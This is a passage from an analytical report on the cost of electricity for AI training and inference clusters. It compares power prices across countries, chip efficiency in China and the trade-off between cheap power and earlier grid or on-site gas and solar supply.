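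The 10 percent share results from assumptions that partly offset each other. The estimate uses a power price 1.7 times Epoch AI's and the PUE of a fairly inefficient building. With Epoch AI's values for both, electricity would cost 4 cents and its share would be about 5 percent. The short hardware life lowers the share by raising the hardware cost per hour. The estimate leaves out the server around the chip, the network and labor, so its total of $0.78 is too low for a training cluster.

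Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and 310 million kWh and cost $490 million. These figures are for one training run instead of a year of operation. The number of GPU-hours comes largely from vague public statements by xAI, but an error in it would change the energy and the cost in proportion, so electricity's share would stay about the same.

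That share is about 8 percent, higher than for the other H100 estimate. Epoch AI calculated that the run used 1.26 kWh per GPU-hour, compared with 1.04 from the measurements, because its estimate allows for more equipment around each chip and a PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI also assumed a higher electricity price, between 8 and 20 cents per kWh. At about 12.6 cents, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, the power cost $39 million. Prices at the ends of the range would give shares of roughly 5 and 13 percent.

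Epoch AI calculated the $490 million in two ways. One multiplies the GPU-hours by hourly rents of $1.90 to $2.20. The other adds the cost of power to the value the GPUs lost during the run. Subtracting power from the total leaves about $450 million for hardware, or $1.83 per GPU-hour. At that rate, an owner would recover SemiAnalysis's full price for an H100, including its share of the server and network, in about two years. This fast depreciation keeps electricity's share at 8 percent despite the high power price. The two methods agree on the total, but both use the same GPU-hours, so their agreement is not evidence that the GPU-hour count is right.

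The 2 to 6 percent energy share in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* is the figure most likely to mislead readers today. It dates from 2024 and covers only four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra). The study also found that energy averaged 9 percent of combined hardware and energy costs across a larger group of models. Adding the cost of research staff, which is 29 to 49 percent of the total, lowers energy's share to about 5 or 6 percent.

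The study also left out the cost of the building. Without the building, land, upkeep and taxes, a GPU-hour in the 1-gigawatt model costs $1.62, and electricity accounts for 8.7 percent of that. This share is almost the same as the 2024 average, even though the chips are several generations newer and each draws far more power.

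## Electricity and total cost in different countries: comparative models

Most of the cost models above use American power prices, but prices vary far more between countries than between most American states. A business in Germany pays about three times the American industrial average per kWh, and a factory in China may pay a third less than the American average. The electricity for one GB200 GPU-hour costs 9 or 10 cents in the cheapest places and may cost as much as 60 cents in Britain.

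### What businesses pay for power

| Place | Cents per kWh | Cents per GPU-hour | Electricity's share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, commercial tariff | 5.4 | 9 | 5% |
| China, industrial average | 6 | 10 | 5% |
| Abu Dhabi, industrial tariff | 7.8 | 13 | 6% |
| United States, industrial average | 8.9 | 15 | 7% |
| Finland | 10.4 | 18 | 9% |
| Beijing and Shanghai | 11 | 19 | 9% |
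| Dubai, industrial tariff | 12.0 | 20 | 10% |
| Sweden | 13.8 | 23 | 11% |
| European Union average | 20.7 | 35 | 16% |
| Germany | 26.0 | 44 | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 21–35 | 36–60 | 16–24% |

The last column shows Epoch AI's total of $2.03 per GPU-hour with its 14 cents for electricity replaced by the local electricity cost and every other cost unchanged. Currency conversions assume $1.15 to the euro and 3.67 UAE dirhams to the dollar.

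The figures for Finland, Sweden and the EU average are for the first half of 2026 and come from Eurostat's *Non-household electricity prices fall further in 2026* (2026). The German price is for the second half of 2025, when it was the third highest in the EU, and comes from Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus businesses pay second highest electricity rates in Europe* (2026), which also uses Eurostat data.

All the European figures except Britain's are prices paid by businesses that use 500 to 2,000 megawatt-hours a year. One NVL72 rack uses about 1,070, so that is enough for between half a rack and two racks. SEAI, Ireland's energy authority, lists European consumption bands, and the largest starts at 150,000 megawatt-hours a year, which is about what 10,000 GB200 GPUs use. Large customers generally pay less per kWh, for the same reasons as in the United States, so the table probably overstates what a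 training cluster would pay in Europe.

The Nordic countries still have the cheapest electricity in the EU, but their advantage has shrunk. Eurostat reports that the average EU price fell 5.4 percent between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while prices in Sweden and Finland rose almost 19 percent. In Finland, the price rose from 7.48 euro cents per kWh in the second half of 2025 to about 9 in the first half of 2026. The increase adds 3 cents to the cost of a GPU-hour, about as much as moving from Georgia to the average American state would at early-2026 prices.

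Electricity prices also vary within China. The 6 cents in the table is the national industrial average that the newsletter ChinaTalk uses. A McKinsey Global Institute cost model implies about 11 cents in Beijing and Shanghai, two of the country's largest data center hubs. *Beyond Benchmarks*, the Chinese estimate for the A800 chip, assumes 14 cents.

In the UAE, each emirate has its own tariffs. ADDC, the Abu Dhabi Distribution Company, charges industrial customers above 1 megawatt 27.0 fils per kWh most of the time and 36.6 fils at peak times (100 fils make a dirham). Peak times are from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. between June and September, or 1,464 hours a year. A cluster with a constant load would therefore pay an average of

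(27.0 × 7,296 + 36.6 × 1,464) ÷ 8,760 = 28.6 fils, or 7.8 cents per kWh

ADDC's commercial customers pay 20.0 fils per kWh, so a data center's bill would fall by 30 percent if ADDC classed it as commercial. Electricity is more expensive in Dubai, where the *Slab Tariff* of DEWA, the city's electricity and water authority, sets an industrial price of 38 fils per kWh for use above 10,000 kWh a month. A fuel surcharge added 6 fils in June 2026, which brought the price to 12.0 cents before tax.

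The British range is wide because three sources imply quite different prices. McKinsey reports that power in London costs 1.9 times as much as in Beijing and Shanghai, which implies 21 cents. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put British industrial prices at about three times American ones, or roughly 27 cents at the early-2026 American average. Majed (2026), in *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale*, an Oxford Economics article, describes Gulf tariffs of 5 to 7 cents as five to seven times lower than the average British tariff, which implies about 35 cents, the highest of the three figures. That average may include smaller customers, so the lower figures are probably closer to what a large cluster would pay.

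### A landlord's costs in Shanghai and London

A 2026 McKinsey model compares the cost of a 100-megawatt, liquid-cooled AI data center in five places: eastern China, northern Virginia, Singapore, northern Sweden and London. It assumes a landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own chips. The levelized cost, which is the facility's lifetime cost divided by its lifetime energy use, is roughly $200 per megawatt-hour in eastern China and almost $380 in London.

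In China, utilities make up 55 percent of the cost, or $110 per megawatt-hour. Power and cooling equipment accounts for just under 30 percent and construction for the rest. If nearly all of the utility cost is electricity, the price is about 11 cents per kWh. London's price is 1.9 times as high, which adds $99 per megawatt-hour. That is 55 percent of the $180 gap between London and China, close to McKinsey's own figure of nearly 60 percent. Equipment also costs less in China because the country manufactures much of it, while British sites may have to meet stricter requirements for backup equipment.

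The 60 percent figure applies only to China and London. Across all five places, utilities account for almost 30 percent of the variation in cost, and power and cooling equipment accounts for about as much. Singapore, for example, needs more cooling because of its climate.

At 1.7 kWh per GPU-hour, the $180 gap comes to about 31 cents. The chips' owner also pays for servers and the network, which cost about $1.48 per GPU-hour in the earlier breakdown of the $2.03 total. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that IT equipment costs about the same worldwide, so the table uses $1.48 for both cities:

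| Cost per GPU-hour | Eastern China | London | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, cooling and electricity | $0.34 | $0.65 | 90% |
| Servers and network | $1.48 | $1.48 | 0% |
| **Total** | **$1.82** | **$2.13** | **17%** |

A landlord in London has costs 90 percent higher than one in eastern China, but a company that owns the chips as well pays only 17 percent more. The difference in power prices alone adds about 17 cents, or 9 percent of the Chinese total. (These totals assume that a Chinese data center can buy GB200s, which American export controls prevent.)

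The conversion is rough because the building's cost per megawatt-hour depends on how heavily the tenants use it. The results look reasonable, though. In Epoch AI's American model, the building and electricity cost 43 cents per GPU-hour, which is between the two figures in the table.

A tenant in London may not pay the whole difference. McKinsey finds that rents vary less between countries than landlords' costs do, and depend more on the type of customer. Tenants who lease space wholesale pay about $150 to $200 per kilowatt a month, while smaller retail customers pay $200 to $380.

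The price of renting the chips also varies little. Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked Google's and Amazon's on-demand prices for H100-generation chips in January 2026. Prices in most of the ten countries they compared were within a 10 percent band, although South Korea's were 23 percent higher. This is consistent with electricity being a small part of the cost, but cloud companies may also accept lower profits in expensive countries to keep their prices similar.

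Building and staff costs differ less between Britain and Spain than power costs do. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) puts construction at $8.5 million per megawatt in Britain, the most expensive market in its sample, and $6.7 million in Spain, the cheapest. If those are megawatts of IT capacity, the gap adds about 6 cents to the cost of a GPU-hour in Britain, using Epoch AI's recovery factor for buildings. Yearly operating costs excluding electricity are $10.6 million for a 30-megawatt site in Britain and $7.1 million for one in Spain, a difference that adds another 3 cents. Spanish businesses pay about 15 cents per kWh for electricity, so the electricity for a GPU-hour costs 10 to 34 cents less there than in Britain.

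KPMG's figures describe ordinary cloud data centers, and AI data centers need more electrical and cooling equipment. KPMG leaves electricity out of its comparison of operating costs because contracts and tariffs vary too much between operators. That variation also affects every national electricity price in this section.

### The United States and the United Arab Emirates

In a comparison for GovAI, Amelia Michael found that the total cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center would be similar in the United States and the UAE. She was testing the common assumption that cheap energy explains American technology companies' great interest in building in the UAE. Buildings cost more in the United States and permits take longer, but energy is cheaper there, the natural environment is more suitable, and the country already has a large data center industry.

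If the totals are right, companies must have other reasons for choosing the UAE. GovAI suggests subsidies, an expectation that costs will fall, the business that an investment might bring, or a wish to hedge against delays in the United States. The estimates are provisional because little data is public and, when Michael made them, nobody had built a data center of 100 megawatts or more in the UAE. The model also leaves out differences in how long it takes to get a grid connection for a large site.

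Majed views the Gulf more favorably and lists cheap energy as one of its main attractions. But most of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Majed's price of 5 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour for Riyadh and Abu Dhabi is far below Britain's, but much closer to the 6.9 cents that the average industrial customer paid in Texas in early 2026 and the 7.5 cents that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for an American data center. Abu Dhabi's industrial tariff averages 7.8 cents at constant load, so power there would cost about half a cent more per GPU-hour than at the Carnegie model's American site. Under the commercial tariff, it would cost about 3.5 cents less per GPU-hour.

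A Gulf site also needs more energy because of the heat. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, running a data center in a hot climate instead of one like Finland's adds $60 million to its lifetime cost, while doubling the American power price adds $441 million. The extra cooling therefore costs as much as a price increase of about 14 percent, which would raise Abu Dhabi's price from 7.8 cents to 8.9. The added cost would be smaller compared with Texas, which is also hot.

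A large data center may not pay the published tariffs. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that the UAE has no competitive wholesale market and that data centers get their power through long-term contracts with state-owned buyers. ADDC also has a separate fixed tariff for customers connected directly to the transmission network, which might well include a 100-megawatt site.

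Majed cites record-low bids for solar power in Dubai as a further advantage, though the state utility buys that power, so data centers benefit only if it passes on the low price. A developer in Texas could contract directly with a solar farm at its price, but Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, notes that UAE regulations don't permit such contracts. Much of the new supply also won't be solar. Chambers reports that a 1-gigawatt gas plant is under construction in Abu Dhabi to serve data center projects, with a 24-year contract to sell its power to the state buyer.

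Majed also attributes low Gulf prices partly to subsidies, which AI data centers in Abu Dhabi may not receive for long. The emirate plans a special tariff under which large users would pay the cost of supplying them instead of relying on other customers, according to MENA TECH. An official at the emirate's energy department wants prices "comparable to anywhere else in the world", as quoted in MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi To Launch Dedicated Power Tariff For AI Data Centre Expansion*.

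Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree with GovAI that the UAE has no substantial cost advantage. They rank it slightly ahead of the United States, largely because projects start sooner in the UAE. Their agreement adds less support than an independent estimate would, because they take their basic equipment and building costs from Epoch AI, which developed its model from Michael's. They also thank Michael for comments on their own model.

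Security costs could also outweigh the difference in power prices. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested scenarios for the 2026 war with Iran in which insurers charge annual premiums of 0.5 or 1 percent of a UAE data center's purchase costs. A GB200 GPU with its share of the building and equipment costs about $73,000 in the earlier breakdown, so the insurance would add 4 to 8 cents per GPU-hour. The scenarios are illustrative, but even the lower premium is almost a third of Abu Dhabi's electricity cost at the industrial tariff.

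### Cheap power and less efficient chips

All the comparisons so far assume the same chip in every country. American export controls keep NVIDIA's best chips out of China, and a data center there that uses less efficient chips gets less computing from each kWh.

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares hypothetical 400-megawatt data centers in the United States and China. Electricity costs 9 cents per kWh at the American site and 6 cents at the Chinese one. The American site uses NVL72 racks, and the Chinese one uses Huawei's CloudMatrix384, the best Chinese system at the time. At a PUE of 1.11, each site has about 360 megawatts for IT equipment. ChinaTalk reserves 48 megawatts of that for ordinary processors and storage, which leaves 312 for the AI systems.

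An NVL72 draws 145 kW and a CloudMatrix384 about 600 kW, so the American site has room for 2,154 systems and the Chinese site for 520. ChinaTalk then estimates how much computation each site can do. It assumes that memory, rather than the chips' calculating speed, is the limit, and that each byte of data from memory supports 200 calculations:

NVL72: 2,154 × 576 terabytes per second × 200 = 248,000 petaFLOPS

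CloudMatrix384: 520 × 1,229 terabytes per second × 200 = 128,000 petaFLOPS

(One petaFLOPS is a million billion calculations per second.) The American site therefore does 1.94 times as much computation with the same power. To compare the two power prices per unit of computation, multiply the Chinese price by that ratio:

6 cents × 1.94 = 11.6 cents

Electricity in China costs a third less per kWh but 29 percent more per calculation. The Chinese site would need a price below 4.6 cents per kWh for its electricity to cost less for the same work.

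The result depends on the assumption that memory is the limit for both systems. Under that assumption, the ratio is the same whether each byte supports 100 calculations or 200. If calculating speed were the limit, the Chinese system would probably do slightly worse. According to ChinaTalk, it has nearly twice the speed of an NVL72 but uses about four times the power, so electricity at 6 cents for the Chinese system would be equivalent to more than 12 cents for the NVL72. The estimate also ignores delays when racks exchange data and assumes that both sites average 60 percent of full power.

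The United States has since allowed NVIDIA to sell China the H200, an older chip than the GB200. By the same method, a Chinese site filled with H200s would reach 227,000 petaFLOPS. Its effective electricity price would rise from 6 cents to 6.6 cents, so China would keep most of the advantage of its cheap power.

The purchase prices matter much more. The table adds up ChinaTalk's estimates for construction, hardware, electricity and staff over three years, which is how long it assumes the chips last:

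| | GB200 in the United States | CloudMatrix384 in China | H200 in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity | $0.57 billion | $0.38 billion | $0.38 billion |
| Staff | $0.18 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.03 billion |
| **Total** | **$10.4 billion** | **$7.0 billion** | **$16.6 billion** |
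| Electricity per petaFLOPS | $2,290 | $2,960 | $1,670 |
| Total per petaFLOPS | $41,700 | $54,500 | $73,400 |

The electricity row uses the rounded prices of 9 and 6 cents, so it differs slightly from ChinaTalk's own totals. The Huawei site costs a third less than the American one in total but 31 percent more per unit of computation. Free electricity would lower the Huawei site's cost to $51,600 per petaFLOPS, still 24 percent above the American figure.

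Inefficient chips also cancel China's advantage in construction costs. A building there costs 40 percent less per megawatt but 16 percent more per petaFLOPS, because the Huawei systems deliver much less computing power per megawatt.

At ChinaTalk's price of $450,000 for a server with eight H200s, the Chinese site costs 76 percent more per petaFLOPS than the American one. At $322,500, the bottom of ChinaTalk's price range, it still costs about 36 percent more. These figures don't support ChinaTalk's conclusion that the H200 would bring China close to the United States in computation per dollar. The H200 nearly closes the gap in computation per kWh, but the hardware costs far more.

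These totals depend on hardware prices that the companies don't publish. ChinaTalk's price of $2.6 million for an NVL72 is lower than Patel and Nishball's $3.1 million, and using the higher price would reduce the Huawei site's disadvantage from 31 to 18 percent. The estimates also leave out the network between NVL72 or CloudMatrix384 racks, and they spread the full cost of a building over only three years, which is too short a period.

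Chip efficiency also changes the comparison with London. McKinsey notes that weaker chips can reverse China's cost advantage. According to ChinaTalk's ratio, Huawei systems use 1.94 times as much electricity as a GB200 for the same computing. At Shanghai's 11 cents per kWh, the computing a GB200 does with one kWh would therefore cost 21 cents in electricity on Huawei systems, the same as on a GB200 cluster in London. The landlord's total cost for the same computing also rises to London's level, from $200 per megawatt-hour to the equivalent of $388.

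Chinese companies may not be able to fill such a site in any case. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei depends on a shrinking stock of foreign memory chips and can't make many CloudMatrix384 systems, and many Chinese data centers sit idle because they lack advanced chips and customers.

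## Cheap power against early power: models that put a price on waiting

The comparisons so far assume that every site opens on the same day. In practice, one site may have power in 18 months while a cheaper one waits years for a grid connection. A company that waits for the cheaper power saves on every kWh afterward but earns nothing from the site in the meantime.

Suppose a GB200 GPU earns $1 an hour more than it costs to own and run, or $8,760 a year, for five years. Power at one site costs 8.34 cents per kWh, as in the running example. Power at another costs twice as much, but that site opens a year sooner. The more expensive power adds about $1,240 a year per GPU, or $6,200 over five years.

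If the late site loses the missed year for good, perhaps because its chips go out of date on the same day regardless of when it opens, the early site gains $8,760 and is worth more despite its higher power bill. If the late site earns the same money a year later, the delay costs only a year's return on that money. At 6 percent, that is about $2,500 per GPU, and the site with cheap power is worth more. Most of the disagreement between published models comes from different assumptions about whether the missed year is lost or postponed, and about how much a GPU earns.

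### One data center in ten countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated what a 100-megawatt data center full of GB200s would be worth to a large cloud company in each of ten countries. Their model projects revenue, purchases, running costs and taxes over twelve years, with new chips every four years. It discounts these amounts at about 6 percent a year after inflation, then adds a final value of eight times average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. In the model, each GPU is in use 70 percent of the time and rents for $10 an hour at first, then for less as newer chips appear.

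Each country's figure is the average of two scenarios. In one, the company waits for a grid connection. In the other, it runs small gas turbines or engines on site until the connection is ready.

An American site is worth about $10 billion on these assumptions. The table shows how much value it would lose from various changes:

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
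| 12-month delay | $543 million |
| Power price doubles | $441 million |
| 6-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 3-month delay | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, 60 percent of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that a company should be willing to pay at least double the American power price to open a year sooner. But a year's delay and a doubled power price cost similar amounts, and the model is too imprecise for the difference to carry much weight. It discounts by whole years, so a delay that pushes chip purchases into the next year can suddenly look cheaper. The model puts the loss from a year's delay at $543 million, while scaling up its three-month loss gives $712 million. Doubling the power price costs as much as a delay of seven to ten months, depending on which figure is used.

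The size of the loss also shows how the model treats the missed year. Moving $10 billion a year into the future at 6 percent costs

$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) = $566 million

which is close to the model's $543 million. The late site therefore earns nearly the same money, only later. That is generous to the late site if today's rents reflect a shortage that ends before it opens.

The model starts from a power price of 7.5 cents per kWh. Each extra cent costs about $59 million over the site's life, and each month of delay costs about $45 million. Virginia's average industrial price was 3.4 cents above Texas's in early 2026. By these figures, a Texas site would lose its price advantage if it opened four or five months later than a Virginia one. A full year's delay costs as much as an extra 9.2 cents per kWh for the life of the site, or 16 cents per GB200 GPU-hour, which is slightly more than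 the entire electricity cost in the running example.

Electricity is less than 5 percent of yearly revenue in the model's base case. This is lower than its 7 percent share of cost in Epoch AI's model because revenue is much higher than cost.

### How delays reorder the countries

The UAE ranks first, with a site there worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States. The United States is second, followed by Finland and Canada. India is fifth and Germany is last. The estimated time to power is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

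These positions change easily. The United States would overtake the UAE if its projects sped up by nine months, and would fall to fifth if they slowed by a year. India would rise to second if it built a year faster. An 18-month delay from the war with Iran would put the UAE fourth.

The top five countries are close together, though, so small changes can reorder them. A one-year delay lowers the American site's value by 5.5 percent, enough to put it behind four others. Doubling its power price would lower the value by 4.4 percent and would probably also drop it a place or two. Speed explains only part of the UAE's lead. A two-month head start is worth about $90 million in the model, but the lead is 3.5 percent of $10 billion, or $350 million. Taxes and other costs probably account for most of the rest, and some of it may come from the whole-year discounting. The ranking is better evidence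 that these countries offer similar returns than that any one of them is the best place to build.

Revenue matters more than any of this. Raising it by 5 percent adds about 8.5 percent to the site's value, or $850 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that power costs become more important when data centers are less profitable, and their numbers show how quickly. A higher power price costs the same number of dollars whatever the chips earn, but the cost of a delay shrinks along with the site's value. If revenue were 11 percent lower, a year's delay and a doubled power price would cost the same. If revenue were halved, the site would be worth roughly $1.5 billion and a year's delay would cost about $80 million, less than a fifth of the cost of doubled power prices. (This assumes that value keeps falling in proportion, which is a long way to stretch one ratio.)

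### The cost of power from sun and gas

Newkirk and colleagues compared four ways of powering the same training cluster of 100,000 H100s at 4,317 locations across the continental United States: the grid, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and two kinds of off-grid solar plant with batteries. They estimated the cluster's load from the measured power of H100 servers and the local weather. Each off-grid plant had to supply the full load in at least 99 percent of hours. Costs are in 2022 dollars, with a discount rate of 7 percent.

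The two solar designs differ in their wiring. Panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current (DC), while the grid uses alternating current (AC). A conventional plant converts the panels' output to AC, and the servers convert it back. An all-DC plant skips both conversions, so it needs no inverters and loses less energy. For a site in West Texas, all-DC power costs 27 cents per kWh and the AC version costs 33 cents, a saving with a present value of $570 million over the project's life. The 27-cent figure is less certain than the 33-cent one because some DC safety equipment isn't yet on the market and few engineers have experience with such systems.

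Solar power is this expensive because the plant has to be big enough to supply the load even in the week with the least sun. Newkirk and colleagues compare two sites with nearly the same yearly sunshine. Power costs 21 cents at the dry site in Colorado and 61 cents at the foggy one in northern California. In their design for Albuquerque, the panels' peak output is about eight times the load, and the plant discards most of the midday power.

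Larger gas plants produce cheaper power. Under the study's scaling rule, doubling a plant's size multiplies its construction cost by 1.59, so each kW costs a fifth less to build. Large turbines also burn less fuel per kWh. Solar plants gain almost nothing from size because a bigger one mostly has more of the same panels and batteries.

| Supply | Cents per kWh | Cents per GB200 GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
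| Grid, Houston | 5.5 | 9 |
| Gas, southeastern Colorado, 500,000 H100s | 14.3 | 24 |
| Gas, southeastern Colorado, 100,000 H100s | 17.3 | 29 |
| Gas, southeastern Colorado, 24,000 H100s | 20.8 | 35 |
| All-DC solar, West Texas | 27 | 46 |
| AC solar, West Texas | 33 | 56 |

The gas rows assume a fuel price of $7.70 per million British thermal units. At $3.01, the lowest state price in the study, the cost in the middle gas row falls from 17.3 to 13.2 cents per kWh. Power from very small plants of 10 to 20 megawatts costs 25 to 30 cents per kWh.

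Grid power generally costs less. Replacing the grid power in Epoch AI's model with all-DC solar from West Texas would raise the total cost of a GB200 GPU-hour from $2.03 to $2.35, or 16 percent. Electricity's share of that cost would rise from 7 to 19 percent.

### Adding the idle hours

Newkirk and colleagues then put a price on the wait. Their speed-adjusted cost of energy is

(cost of the power supply + value of GPU-hours missed before opening) ÷ energy delivered

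with all three discounted to the present. Each missed GPU-hour counts as $2.40, the rental price of an H100 in May 2025. They reason that a company whose own work is worth less than this should rent its chips out instead, so the rent is the least an hour can be worth. At that price, a year without 100,000 GPUs costs $2.1 billion.

Solar plants take two years to build in the model and gas plants four, because of the wait for turbines. Grid connections take between two and a half and five years, depending on the region. In southeastern Colorado the wait reverses the order of the two off-grid options:

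| | Energy alone | Time to open | Speed-adjusted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-DC solar | 28.8 cents per kWh | 2 years | 73.1 cents |
| Gas | 17.3 cents per kWh | 4 years | 126.0 cents |

Waiting adds 44 cents to the solar plant's cost and 109 cents to the gas plant's, which in both cases is more than the electricity itself costs.

All-DC solar has the lowest speed-adjusted cost in 85 percent of locations. The grid has the lowest in the other 15 percent, such as East Texas and Georgia, where the study assumes power below 6 cents and a three-year wait. If companies could build gas plants in three years instead of four, solar would have the lowest speed-adjusted cost in 55 percent of locations, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent.

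The study also calculated how much a GPU-hour must be worth for solar to match the grid. The median is $1.61, and values range from under $1 in the sunniest regions to over $4 in cloudy ones. The median is well below $2.40, but how secure the result is depends on what the $2.40 should include.

### What a missed hour is worth

A company that opens a year late loses a year of rent, but it may also postpone a very large purchase of chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a delayed project may have little money tied up in them. Charging the full rent for each missed hour ignores the cost the company avoided.

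Newkirk and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say that counting from the start of the project doesn't assume that a company buys its chips on the first day and leaves them idle, "a strategy no operator would adopt". All the options share any wait before the fastest one opens, so that wait hardly affects which one wins. This supports their choice of when to start counting, but it doesn't justify charging the full $2.40 for each hour after that.

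A rough correction is possible using the earlier estimate by Patel and Nishball, who put the full cost of an H100 at $1.42 an hour, including about 9 cents for electricity. Subtracting the other $1.33 from the rent leaves $1.07. If the building already exists, the company avoids only the cost of the servers and network, about 86 cents an hour, which leaves $1.54. Both results are below the median break-even of $1.61, so the grid would beat solar in more than half of the locations, even with the study's long waits for a connection.

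The full rent is sometimes the right price for waiting, because a company with a fixed delivery schedule may have to take its chips whether or not it has power for them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect such schedules to become more common. The rent may also understate what an hour is worth to a developer racing to finish a model.

A GB200 GPU uses about 1.6 times as much energy as an H100, so expensive power adds more to its running cost, and the median break-even rises to about $2.60 per GPU-hour. Published revenue figures fall on both sides of that threshold. Modo Energy, a research firm, calculates that Microsoft's contract with the cloud company IREN pays $9.7 million a year per megawatt of IT capacity, while another cloud company, Nebius, reports $20 to $25 million for four recent deals. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* gives $10 to $12 billion per gigawatt. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis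 put the price of large amounts of computing available soon at up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year.

The table converts these at 2.09 kW per GPU and subtracts the $1.89 of costs other than electricity in Epoch AI's model:

| Source of revenue figure | Revenue per GPU-hour | Left after other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Modo Energy, IREN contract | $2.31 | $0.42 |
| Cleanview | $2.39–2.86 | $0.50–0.97 |
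| Modo Energy, Nebius deals | $4.77–5.96 | $2.88–4.07 |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues, opening price | $7.00 | $5.11 |
| SemiAnalysis, upper end | $11.93 | $10.04 |

The $7.00 figure is the $10 rent multiplied by 70 percent use. It is more than three times the full cost of a GPU-hour and three times what the IREN contract pays, so it is a high assumption for a typical long contract. This comparison overstates the gap, because the model's rent falls every year while the contract figure is a five-year average. The assumption also isn't extreme by the standards of August 2026. In the bottom three rows, the amount left after other costs is above the break-even of about $2.60, so a company in a typical location can justify paying for off-grid solar to open sooner. At the IREN and Cleanview figures, the amount left is well below the break-even, so waiting for the grid is the better choice.

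*EFLOPS >> MWs* (2025), by the consulting firm CRA, estimates that opening a data center a year sooner justifies paying almost 25 percent more for energy, compared with more than 100 percent in the ten-country model. It assumes that the data center costs $12 million per megawatt and that its owner expects a 30 percent return on equity. But $12 million is only about a third of the purchase cost per megawatt in the earlier breakdown of Epoch AI's total, so it probably excludes most of the cost of the chips. Scaling the result up in proportion would give a premium of about two thirds.

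### How long the wait really is

Newkirk and colleagues had no systematic data on how long data centers wait for a grid connection, so they used the time new power plants took to go from first request to commercial operation. They list this substitution among the study's limitations. Power plants and data centers go through different reviews.

Available estimates of how long data centers wait for grid power vary widely. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected estimates of one to three years for the United States as a whole, three years for California and up to seven for northern Virginia. Large American projects that relied on the grid took an average of 25 months to start operating, according to Epoch AI's data. The ten-country model uses 30 months to allow for longer queues and for the data's likely bias toward fast projects.

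A 30-month wait for the grid would considerably weaken the case for solar. A solar plant that takes two years gains 24 months if a grid connection takes four years, but only six if it takes 30 months. With the six-month gain, each GPU-hour has to be worth about four times as much to pay for the same expensive power. The real gain is probably somewhat more than six months, because the 30 months exclude early planning and permits, while the solar plant's two years include permitting. But in northern Virginia, the study's proxy for the grid wait may be too short.

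The two years for solar could also be optimistic. A design for 50,000 GPUs in southern California needs 447 megawatts of panels, which would cover about 1,900 acres at the study's ratio of land to capacity. The study assumes that companies can get this land without delay, but a solar developer told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permitting was the main obstacle to such projects because of the land they need. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (2026) says that large sites that must run almost without interruption usually still need a grid connection, even with on-site renewable power.

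The study's assumption about gas matters even more. It assumes a gas plant takes four years, which applies to plants built around turbines with a three-year wait for delivery. It doesn't model reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines. In Epoch AI's data, projects with on-site power as their main source opened after an average of 13 months, and the ten-country model assumes 18. When Newkirk and colleagues test a two-year gas plant in southeastern Colorado, the speed-adjusted cost of gas falls from 126 to 65 cents per kWh, below solar's 73.

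The finding that solar is the best choice in 85 percent of the country is therefore weak, because it requires that gas and grid power both be slow to arrive and that waiting be valued at the full rental price. The unadjusted costs are more reliable. So is the more general result that a wait of several years can cost more than the difference between power sources, as long as rents stay well above the cost of the chips.

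### Paying for speed only while it helps

Early power is much easier to justify when a company uses on-site gas only until the grid connection arrives, because it pays the higher price for a year or two rather than the 25 years it would with off-grid solar.

In the ten-country model, when the company uses gas as a bridge, doubling the price of the turbines lowers the site's value by $168 million, and doubling the price of the fuel lowers it by $20 million. The turbines and fuel therefore cost roughly $190 million together. The bridge lets an American site open after 18 months instead of 30, which is worth about $540 million. By the same arithmetic as before, the bridge would still pay for itself if revenue were nearly 40 percent lower, whereas paying double for power permanently stopped being worthwhile after an 11 percent drop. These figures leave out the turbines' upkeep and their value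 as backup or for resale once the grid connection is ready.

Modo Energy's price for power from on-site gas engines, 12.5 cents per kWh with everything included, supports the same conclusion. At that price, the electricity for a GB200 GPU-hour would cost 21 cents, 7 cents more than in the running example. Even the IREN contract leaves 42 cents an hour after other costs, so running on gas would earn more than standing idle. The supply of engines and small turbines limits how many companies can do this. But Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect more than half of new American data center capacity each year to use on-site power by 2028.

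Better procedures could also shorten the queue. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but struggles to deliver it to them. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* blames most of the delay on handling applications one at a time and repeating studies when speculative applicants drop out. It proposes that grid planners pick suitable sites in advance, which would save an estimated three and a half to four years. If reforms saved even half that time, most of the premium for early power would disappear.

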